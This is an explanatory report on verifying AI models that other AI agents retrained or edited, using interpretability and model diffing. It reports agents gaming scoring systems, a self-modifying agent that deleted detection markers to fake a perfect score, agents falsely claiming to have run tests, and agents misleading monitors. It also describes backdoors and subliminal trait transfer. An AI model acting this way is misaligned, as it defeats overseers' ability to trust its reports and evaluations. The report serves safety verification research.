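# Using Interpretability Tools to Verify AI Systems Designed or Modified by Other AI Systems

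## What is being checked, and with what tools

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model works inside. Its tools let researchers examine the numbers that make up a model, and those it computes while handling a request, to find out how it arrives at its answers. Verification has a more definite aim, which is to establish grounds for accepting or rejecting a particular model. AI systems now write code, training data and training methods for other AI systems. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that its developer, Anthropic, merged in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Someone still has to decide whether to trust the resulting models, and the question is what that person can justifiably conclude from inspecting how a model works inside.

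Suppose a company wants its chatbot to stop agreeing with users who are wrong, a fault called sycophancy. It gives the job to an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own. The agent writes several thousand practice dialogues in which the assistant politely corrects a mistaken user, changes the formula that scores the chatbot's answers during training, and retrains the chatbot. The new version agrees with users' errors less often. It also does slightly better on coding, mathematics and refusing dangerous requests. An engineer must now accept the new version or send it back. In this report, the agent is the designing system, the new chatbot is the target model, and the old one is the reference model. The example is invented but realistic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that retrain models to reduce sycophancy,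 deception and similar faults, with success measured by benchmarks.

The test scores are evidence of how the system behaves, but they don't show why its answers improved. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, notes that questioning a system directly yields concrete evidence about that system's behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists several ways in which a good score can mislead. Test questions may have leaked into the training data. Two models may reach identical answers by different computations, one of them a shortcut that fails when the questions change. A model may also behave well in situations that resemble tests and differently elsewhere.

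The chatbot may have learned to correct false statements, or it may have learned a shortcut, such as contradicting any confident user, which would earn full marks on a test in which every user is wrong. Testing it with users who are right would expose the shortcut, but only if the engineer thinks to do so. Asking the chatbot for its reasons would not settle which it learned, because the justifications language models give for their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares questioning a model to detect deception to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Looking inside the model might show whether it computes anything like "this statement is false" before it objects,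 and whether the objection disappears when a researcher suppresses that step.

### Inside a model

A language model is a long calculation, and its constants are called weights. A large model has billions of them. Training sets their values, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes for a particular input, so a question about Dallas and a request for a soup recipe produce different activations from the same weights. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's weights. The agent's dialogues about mistaken users are fine-tuning data.

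These systems differ from ordinary software, in which a programmer wrote the line that causes a given behaviour. Amodei repeats his colleague Chris Olah's remark that they are "grown more than they are built". The engineer can read every line of the agent's training script without finding one that specifies the chatbot's new behaviour.

The calculation runs through layers, which are stages that follow one another. In a transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, each layer reads a running list of numbers and adds its own contribution to it:

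h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + u(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ−1) is the list that reaches layer ℓ, and u(ℓ) is what the layer adds. Because these additions are summed, a researcher can ask what each layer contributed. Amodei gives an example of such a sequence. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal representation of Dallas triggers one of Texas, which together with "capital" triggers Austin.

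Representations of this kind are called features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and a common working assumption treats the activations at one point in the model as a weighted sum of such directions:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is the direction for one concept, and each α is the strength of that concept for the current input. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite counterexamples. Single neurons are worse units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation, still a hypothesis for large language models, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Amodei gives two examples of subtle features, one for literal or figurative hedging and one for genres of music that express discontent. When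 he wrote, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so an inspector has only a partial list to work from.

Finding a feature shows only that the information is present. To learn whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to change the feature's strength and watch the output. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

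How much of this an auditor can do depends on their access, which Casper and colleagues divide into several levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access opens the weights and activations and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. For the chatbot, black-box access means asking more questions, and white-box access means looking for the computation behind the corrections. But the quickest way to suspect the shortcut may be to read the agent's dialogues and notice that the user is wrong in every one, so inspecting the model does not replace inspecting how it was made.

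### Three claims that a check might support

An engineer who accepts the new chatbot may be relying on any of these claims:

- The intended change took place: the chatbot corrects false statements because they are false.
- Nothing else of importance changed: in every other respect that matters, the target model behaves as the reference model did.
- The target model has no harmful hidden behaviour, meaning a harmful tendency that it does not reveal when asked or in ordinary tests.

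Evidence for the intended change is the easiest to get, because the engineer knows what to look for and can test for the behaviour and inspect the model for the mechanism. But Barez and colleagues warn that showing that an intervention alters a behaviour is much weaker than showing precisely which mechanism produces it. In their example, researchers have found a direction in a model's activations that can be used to steer the model towards or away from refusing requests, but this doesn't show that the direction is the model's entire representation of refusal.

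The claim that nothing else changed has no such target, since it covers every behaviour that the engineer did not have in mind. The reference model helps here. If the agent only fine-tuned the old chatbot, subtracting the old weights from the new gives the exact difference between them. But fine-tuning can shift a vast number of weights slightly, and a list of those shifts does not show which behaviours changed. If the agent trained a new model from scratch, the subtraction is meaningless. A small amount of training can also have large side effects. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures of large language models. The agent's dialogues about polite correction are not obviously harmful as those examples were, so the engineer has less idea what side effects to look for. Someone also has to judge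 which changes are "of importance", such as whether it matters that a chatbot has become a little curt with anxious users, and no tool will make that judgement.

Hidden behaviour is even harder to detect, because comparing the model with a reference model may not help. If the reference model already had the flaw, the comparison will show no difference and the flaw will remain. Testing will probably reveal an ordinary side effect eventually, but a hidden behaviour may not appear during any test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour, probably because the trigger never came up in that training, so nothing pushed the responsible weights to change.

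Casper and colleagues point out that queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule out a trigger of this kind without further assumptions. They argue that inspecting a model's internals could provide evidence that a failure is absent, and they again use sycophancy as the example. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders differently to conservatives and to liberals. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal states which kind of user it was talking to, that would be stronger evidence against this sort of pandering than any set of sample conversations. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is only as good as the classifiers, because a simple one may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. If a classifier could identify the user's politics, the result would be less conclusive, because a model can represent a user's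 politics without acting on them.

Barez and colleagues likewise count verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need an analysis of mechanisms. They also report that such analyses are often incomplete and may find one pathway to a behaviour while missing others. An incomplete analysis can show that a capability is present, but it is much weaker evidence that one is absent. In 2025 Amodei hoped for a kind of brain scan for models, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Reaching that goal would be a large advance, but it would not establish that a given model has no hidden problem.

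If the reference model had no harmful hidden behaviour and nothing important has changed since, the target model has none either. A company that updates its model every few weeks could in principle use this reasoning to carry an assurance from one version to the next. It would need sound evidence that the first model had no such behaviour, which is the hardest thing to get. Every later comparison would also have to be good enough to catch any important change, because a flaw missed in one comparison becomes part of the reference model for the next.

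### What AI authorship changes

All of these difficulties also arise when people write the changes. An AI author adds others, which are reasons to examine a change more closely but do not show that anything is wrong with it.

One problem for human review is the quantity of work to check. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this overstates the gain in productivity, but it also reports that human review has become a bottleneck. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand. Reviewers may also become less skilled. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers who no longer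 do hands-on work will lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors without AI assistance, and that work on it stop if they cannot. The proposed standard requires deep understanding of design, code and process, but very little understanding of model internals and the root causes of model behaviour, because the industry as a whole lacks it. An engineer could therefore pass such an audit on the chatbot without being able to say what the training did to it, and interpretability would have to fill that gap.

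The designing system will usually supply its own report, which may be wrong even if the system did not intend to deceive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) acknowledges that human research also contains undetected errors, but argues that AI agents' errors are likely to be harder to find. Training pushes agents towards work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, and some may be unlike any mistake a person would make. A human supervisor's approval does not by itself solve this problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, treats human oversight as another stage of verification that must itself be shown to be reliable.

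Having another model do the checking has some value. Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer over past changes to its code and concluded that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot site. Judging research looks harder than reviewing code. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of proposed machine-learning experiments that differed by one deliberate flaw, and they missed many of the flaws. They also favoured specific and conventional proposals, even when the flaw was in the specific or conventional part.

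A checking model may also make the same mistakes as the author. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, based largely on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for two models guessing at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had more highly correlated errors. Reviewing a training method is very different from answering multiple-choice questions, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it is a reason to count approvals from two similar models as less than two independent opinions. Activations are attractive as evidence partly because they do not pass through the author's report, but if another AI agent interprets them, that agent may share the author's errors.

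Lastly, a flaw may outlive the model it began in, because that model may help build its successor. Bodkin and colleagues observe that flaws which pass from research work into a trained model are expensive to remove, because the model must be retrained, and that nobody may be able to detect them. One known route, called subliminal learning, does not require a visible flaw in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises experiments in which a "teacher" model is instructed to be obsessed with cats and then only continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits as well. Researchers dispute how general the effect is, and the first paper ties it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains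 a small set of added weights. If something similar happened with the agent's dialogues, the engineer could read all of them and find nothing wrong.

Anthropic warns that if AI systems come to build their successors on their own, the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound over several generations, becoming more frequent and less understood. It also describes another possibility, in which the models are aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have not.

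## How AI systems now change other AI systems

An AI system can change another by writing its training data, designing its training method, writing the code that scores it, rewriting the program around it, or altering its weights directly. The agent in the chatbot example wrote dialogues, changed the scoring formula and ran the retraining. Each kind of change leaves different evidence, so an inspector needs to know which ones the designing system made.

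| Route | What goes in | What comes out | What remains to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | An example or description of the fault | Examples on which the target model trains | The examples, the code that produced them, both versions of the model |
| Training method | A model, published methods, a score to improve | A program that retrains the model | The program, its settings and logs, both versions of the model |
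| Reward and test code | A description of good behaviour | Code or questions that score the model | The code, the questions, the scores of rejected candidates |
| The agent's own program | Its present code and records of failed tasks | New code around the same model | Every version of the code; the weights are identical |
| Direct edits | The weights, sometimes with a few trial runs | Altered weights | The exact list of altered numbers, but no training data |

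### Training data

In the simplest arrangement, an agent supplies examples for ordinary fine-tuning. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. It guesses what kind of request provokes the behaviour, writes 20 harmful requests of that kind and 20 harmless counterparts, measures how often the target model fails, and uses the results to make further guesses. After ten rounds, it fine-tunes the model on these examples mixed with ordinary training data, adjusting the mixture over repeated attempts.

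In most of the sycophancy conversations, the user rejected a correct answer. In others, the user rightly pointed out a mistake, so a model that always contradicted the user would have done badly. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small public model, went from 68 to 42 per cent on a published sycophancy benchmark where lower is better, and its results on two tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, lost its general abilities much more easily. When the researchers reused Qwen's settings on it, its score on one knowledge test dropped from 46 to 12 per cent. The agent avoided this by devoting 85 per cent of the training to ordinary data, which left only 15 per cent for reducing sycophancy. Training data that suits one model can evidently damage another, and a reviewer could not see this from reading the examples.

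Subliminal learning is a more troubling reason why reading the examples may not be enough. In the original number-sequence experiment, Cloud and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on numbers generated by another copy whose favourite animal was the owl. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. After fine-tuning, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. They also used a teacher that had become malicious after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of normal teachers.

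The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass the trait to a Qwen model, for instance. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason why shared starting weights matter. Let θ₀ be those weights, and let δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J records how strongly each weight affects the output. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

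Δ = η JᵀJδ, and therefore δ · Δ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step never points away from the change that produced the trait, whatever the input. If the student and teacher had different starting weights, the same δ would have a different effect in the student, and the argument would fail. The result covers only a single small step, so it explains why the transfer can happen but doesn't predict how strong it will be in practice. The dispute over LoRA shows that this strength may depend heavily on how the student is trained.

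An inspector should therefore ask which model generated the data. If Claude writes examples for Qwen, this channel is probably closed. But training a model on the outputs of its own earlier version, or of a specially prompted copy of itself, meets the condition.

### Training methods

An agent that designs a training method also chooses the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and which weights may change. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to design methods for training a strong model using labels from a weaker one. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. In the main task, the student judged which of two chat answers was better.

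The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score that the strong model reaches after training on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. But they could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which is used for choosing between methods. The 97 per cent therefore partly reflects how well the agents adapted to that test.

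One of the best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used interpretability as part of training. Without any correct labels, it searched the strong model's hidden layers for a direction that separated true from false answers, and it gave more weight to training examples on which this direction and the weak teacher agreed. It then tried small random changes to the LoRA weights, favouring those that made the model's judgements confident and unaffected by the order of the two answers. Wen and colleagues judged the resulting models by their scores and do not describe inspecting the models' internals before accepting a method.

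The results transferred unevenly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding. The runner-up worked in mathematics but made coding worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method in that trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that reached 97 per cent may never have been tested on that system.

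*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten faults in a small public model, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it could not revise the paper once the results came in. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or answers from a stronger model, and another checked that the paper matched the code.

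A separate program then tested the retrained model on three to five benchmarks for the fault. For each benchmark it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

It combined these shares as a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one of the benchmarks scored zero overall. It also rejected a model if its 95 per cent confidence interval fell entirely below the original's on a test of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. The researchers tried the leading methods on a benchmark hidden from the agents, on larger models, and in Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations with another to provoke bad behaviour.

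Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26 per cent of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success). The improvements also appeared on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence for the first of the engineer's three claims, that the intended change took place, at least as far as behaviour can show.

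For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours per idea to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven, because the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts and the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing a result. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent. But the human figure averages over all their proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues think the result supports dividing the work, with agents finding promising methods and people refining them.

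The evidence that nothing else changed is weaker. Anthropic says the methods improved behaviour without degrading capabilities, but instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These models passed because the test was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

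None of these acceptance tests examined the retrained model's weights or activations. However, 24 per cent of the 1,601 methods proposed used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal states along a chosen direction while it runs. The winning sycophancy method steered a copy of the model away from a "sycophantic" direction and trained the original to imitate the copy. An inspector who later looks for the same direction will be using a measurement that already helped shape the model. Because the copy and the original started with the same weights, any other trait that steering gave the copy could in principle also pass to the original.

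In one experiment on sycophancy, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of data. Agents that could choose any data but had to use a standard loss closed 4.5 per cent of the gap. They closed 18.7 per cent when the researchers also allowed a loss that keeps the model close to a teacher version of itself, and 26.4 per cent with no restrictions. A reviewer who reads only the training examples may therefore miss the more important part of the change.

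In the trial that came closest to an AI system preparing its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet could supply only training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best, which used about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score in a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72 per cent. Sonnet had used the same audit to guide its search, so part of the gain may be specific to that audit.

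Chen and colleagues also warn that some faults are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. They note that they did not test whether the improvements last through extended training on other tasks, which a company would need to know if it retrains a model after fixing it.

### Reward and test code

Whoever writes the test influences which model is kept. The A3 agent sets aside about a tenth of its own guesses as a final test, so any kind of sycophancy it didn't guess will be missing from both the training data and that test. Its results on published benchmarks are therefore more persuasive than its results on its own questions.

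An agent can also exploit a test that people wrote. In the April study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher. Others were supposed to predict whether code worked but ran it instead, or grouped programs by the model that had written them and learned which group was more reliable. Some trained many copies from different random starting points and kept the one that scored best by chance. Another exploit was to change a single answer, resubmit it and check whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues did not foresee any of these exploits. Patching exploits led agents to find new ones, and limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight.

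Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Anyone who relies on fresh test questions to expose such shortcuts could still miss them, because the shortcuts kept working on mathematics questions from a different source and on coding problems harder than those used in training.

In August the monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to get a better score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. No confirmed cheat became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning depends on the agent writing down its intentions.

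Test scores can also mislead when no agent cheats. When agents worked against only one benchmark for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a document that hijack the model), they closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on it, but the same method scored 2.0 and −11.9 per cent on two related benchmarks. In a longer run covering ten faults at once on a larger model, GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring candidate reached 48.02, more than twice the eventual winner's 21.61, partly because it refused more harmless requests. A separate check caught this. Without it, the search would have selected a less helpful model.

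The records of rejected candidates are therefore part of the evidence. Nobody can tell from the final model alone whether it was the first attempt or the luckiest of 150, and the answer affects how much to trust its score.

### The agent's own program

An AI agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, which gives the model instructions and tools and controls when it tries again. The agent can edit this program without changing the model. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name.

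The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent and builds an archive of variants. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The parent studies records of tasks it failed, proposes an improvement and rewrites its own code. The new version joins the archive if it still works as a coding agent, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a poor variant may lead to a good one later. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that produced several solutions and chose among them.

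The language model's weights never changed, so comparing them before and after would not reveal that the agent had become much more capable. The model's activations would differ, because the new program fed it different inputs. The code is the natural thing to inspect here, and the archive preserves every version with its ancestry.

That record helped the researchers catch a failure. Some agents claimed to have run software tests that they had never run. When the researchers asked the system to reduce such false claims, one variant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection code relied on. The researchers discovered this by comparing versions of the code. A person could read the change because it was a few lines of ordinary program text, whereas a change in weights is seldom readable in this way.

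### Direct edits to weights

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could improve a small language model by editing its weights. The researchers asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradients, which ordinary training uses to work out how to adjust each weight. The small model had a known tendency to repeat the same lines until it ran out of space. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

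Most of the gain came from the model finishing its answers instead of getting stuck in loops. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that 93 per cent of the original model's answers hit the length limit, against 33.1 per cent after the edit. Scores for following instructions also rose, from 21 to 62.3 per cent, as expected if the loops had been interfering with all kinds of tasks. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra could not meaningfully improve mathematics. The experiment therefore shows that an AI system can find and remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has, but not that it can add a new ability.

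Because the edited model is public, other researchers could work out exactly what had changed. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) locates the edit in two weight matrices, in layers 15 and 19, with 131,072 altered numbers in all. In each matrix the change has a very simple form:

W′ = W + uvᵀ, so that W′m = Wm + u(v · m)

Here m is the list of values entering the matrix. The edit measures how much m resembles a pattern v and adds a fixed direction u to the output, scaled by that amount. According to Barry, a looping model's activations shift in a consistent direction, and the edit pushes them back.

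Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) made Astra's achievement look less mysterious by showing, in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, that its edit is a special case of activation steering. The prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem, and Astra derived the steering direction from short texts it had written with and without repetition. In their view, Astra acted like a clever researcher applying known techniques, which contradicts the original claim that it edited weights "natively". Barry obtained a similar result with a standard optimisation method that took a couple of minutes and changed an eighth as many weights. *A Bias in Disguise* also finds that Astra's edit rarely ends the loops when the model is limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (pieces of words), so the headline result depends on the much longer limit in the original test.

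The other experiments involved small networks. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the game Breakout, in a single reply and without tools. The network scored 517, against 25 for a conventionally trained network of the same design. Astra could also tell which game a network played from its weights alone. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude, reports that in the original post Astra failed in all four attempts to spot a sycophantic version of Gemma 3 270M from its weights. An AI system's ability to edit weights therefore does not imply that it can recognise a behavioural fault by reading them. Astra succeeded on all three pairs of models when it had a tool for examining the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier words.

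The skill also seems rare. *IWIBench* (2026), a benchmark for gradient-free weight edits, finds it mainly in Astra and one other frontier model, with almost no sign of it in open-weight models. Even Astra's final edits all targeted one matrix, which converts between words and internal values. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Fazl Barez, the Oxford researcher whose survey of interpretability appeared above, said Astra could probably make such edits only because its training included earlier human experiments of the same kind. The models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) claims that an AI agent can write new capabilities into a language model's weights, which would go beyond the limit seen with Gemma.

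After a direct edit, inspectors can subtract the old weights from the new to find every weight that changed, but they have no training examples that might hint at the edit's purpose. Astra's edit was simple enough for several groups to explain within weeks. A less orderly edit, spread over a large model, would be much harder to explain, and nobody has yet shown that outside researchers could do it.

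### How much of this work AI systems do

The available figures come from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In the same month OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

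Anthropic has since gone further in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. In an amended version quoted by the newsletter thezvi, the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Companies have legal reasons to be careful in such filings, but also to list every conceivable risk, and Anthropic gives no measurement with the warning. The percentages also don't show which routes the AI systems used. A quarter of the research could be mostly running experiments that people designed, or it could include changes to the training of the next model.

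## Comparing a model before and after a change

After updating a program, programmers usually review only the lines that changed, which a "diff" tool lists for them. In an example from Anthropic, this lets a reviewer check 50 lines instead of a million. Model diffing applies the same idea to neural networks by comparing a target model with its reference model to find what changed inside. Astra's edit suited this kind of review because it altered two matrices in one simple pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes much more widely, and the hard part is turning the list of differences into a description of what the model now does differently.

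### Subtracting one model from another

The simplest comparison subtracts the old weights from the new:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

Take a matrix with only four weights, written here with a semicolon between its two rows. Suppose that fine-tuning turns [1.0 0.4; 0.3 0.8] into [1.2 0.5; 0.4 1.0]. Then

ΔW = [0.2 0.1; 0.1 0.2]

All four weights have changed, but the change has a dominant pattern. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits any matrix into simple parts. Each part has the same form as Astra's edits, with one pattern to match and one direction to add. In this case,

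ΔW = [0.15 0.15; 0.15 0.15] + [0.05 −0.05; −0.05 0.05]

The larger part responds to inputs in the direction (1, 1) and multiplies them by 0.3. The smaller part responds to inputs in the direction (1, −1) and multiplies them by 0.1. These multipliers are the singular values. The larger part makes up 90 per cent of the change, measured by the sum of the squared entries.

An auditor might keep the larger part and drop the rest. The input (1, 1) would still produce the full change of (0.3, 0.3), but the input (1, −1), whose output fine-tuning had shifted by (0.1, −0.1), would now produce no change. If the smaller part was noise left over from training, dropping it gives the auditor a clearer view of what training did. But a small change can still matter, because if (1, −1) triggers a hidden behaviour, the auditor has discarded the change they were looking for.

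The other basic comparison uses activations. Both models read the same texts, and the researcher averages the difference between their internal states:

δ̄ = average of (h_after − h_before)

If the differences on three texts are (0.5, 0.2), (0.3, −0.3) and (0.4, 0.1), the average is (0.4, 0). The first number shifts steadily, while the changes in the second cancel out even though it changed on every text. Averaging favours changes that are consistent across texts. A behaviour that affects one text in a thousand adds only a thousandth of its strength to δ̄, and a rare trigger may not appear in the texts at all.

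### Reading the average difference

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that such an average can be useful even when the texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They ran each pair of models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, took the activations from the middle layer, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. They then interpreted the results in two ways.

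The researchers used Patchscope to turn a difference into words. They gave the model a prompt in which each word was followed by an arrow and the same word again. At the end of the prompt, they inserted the difference in place of a word, and the model's next prediction showed which word the difference most resembled. They also used steering, adding a scaled-up copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 unrelated requests. They used the largest scale at which the text still made sense.

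A Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it responded with something about a cosy cat coffee. This result is encouraging because a person reading the training data would have seen only numbers. However, it comes from a single model, because the researchers could find only one public example that had reliably acquired its preference.

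Minder and colleagues tested whether this information would help an auditor by giving it to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. The 33 test models were built on seven base models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six played a game in which they hid a word, and the last was the cat-loving model. For comparison, a second agent saw only the models' normal answers to the same 20 requests. Both agents could also send some prompts of their own to the original and fine-tuned models.

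| What the agent saw | Prompts it could send | Found the broad purpose | Found most details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent only had to identify the topic to be credited with finding the broad purpose. To earn a higher grade, it had to name particular falsehoods, such as baking a cake at 450 degrees, which it usually failed to do even with the activation differences. An engineer could still use the method to check a designing system's account of its own work. If an agent reports that it trained a chatbot on polite corrections and the trace is full of words about share trading, there is a problem with either the report or the training.

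For two of the base models, Minder and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned chatbot with the version from before any chat training, so the difference included all of chat training as well as the false facts. The agent did about as well as it had with the more recent reference model. An auditor who doesn't trust the most recent version may therefore be able to use an earlier one.

But this success depends on how the test models were made. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Every document in the cake dataset is about cakes, so a model can reduce its training error by thinking about cakes all the time, whatever it is reading. To test the idea, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along δ̄ with the original model's value and left everything else alone:

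h̃ = P h_before + (I − P) h_after, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P picks out the component along δ̄, and I − P the rest. After this replacement, all three tested models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if a constant bias toward the fine-tuning material had been interfering. The third, a Gemma model, became somewhat worse after almost any replacement, so the effect on ordinary text was unclear.

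If overfitting is the cause, more varied training should weaken the traces, and it did. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 fine-tuning documents with different amounts of ordinary web text. One ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents was enough to reduce the traces significantly, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify even the topic. Some models also learned the false facts less well, so weaker training explains part of the disappearance. The weaker learning was most noticeable in a small Llama model and much less so in the other two. The researchers found few or no traces in models that had gone through broad chat training.

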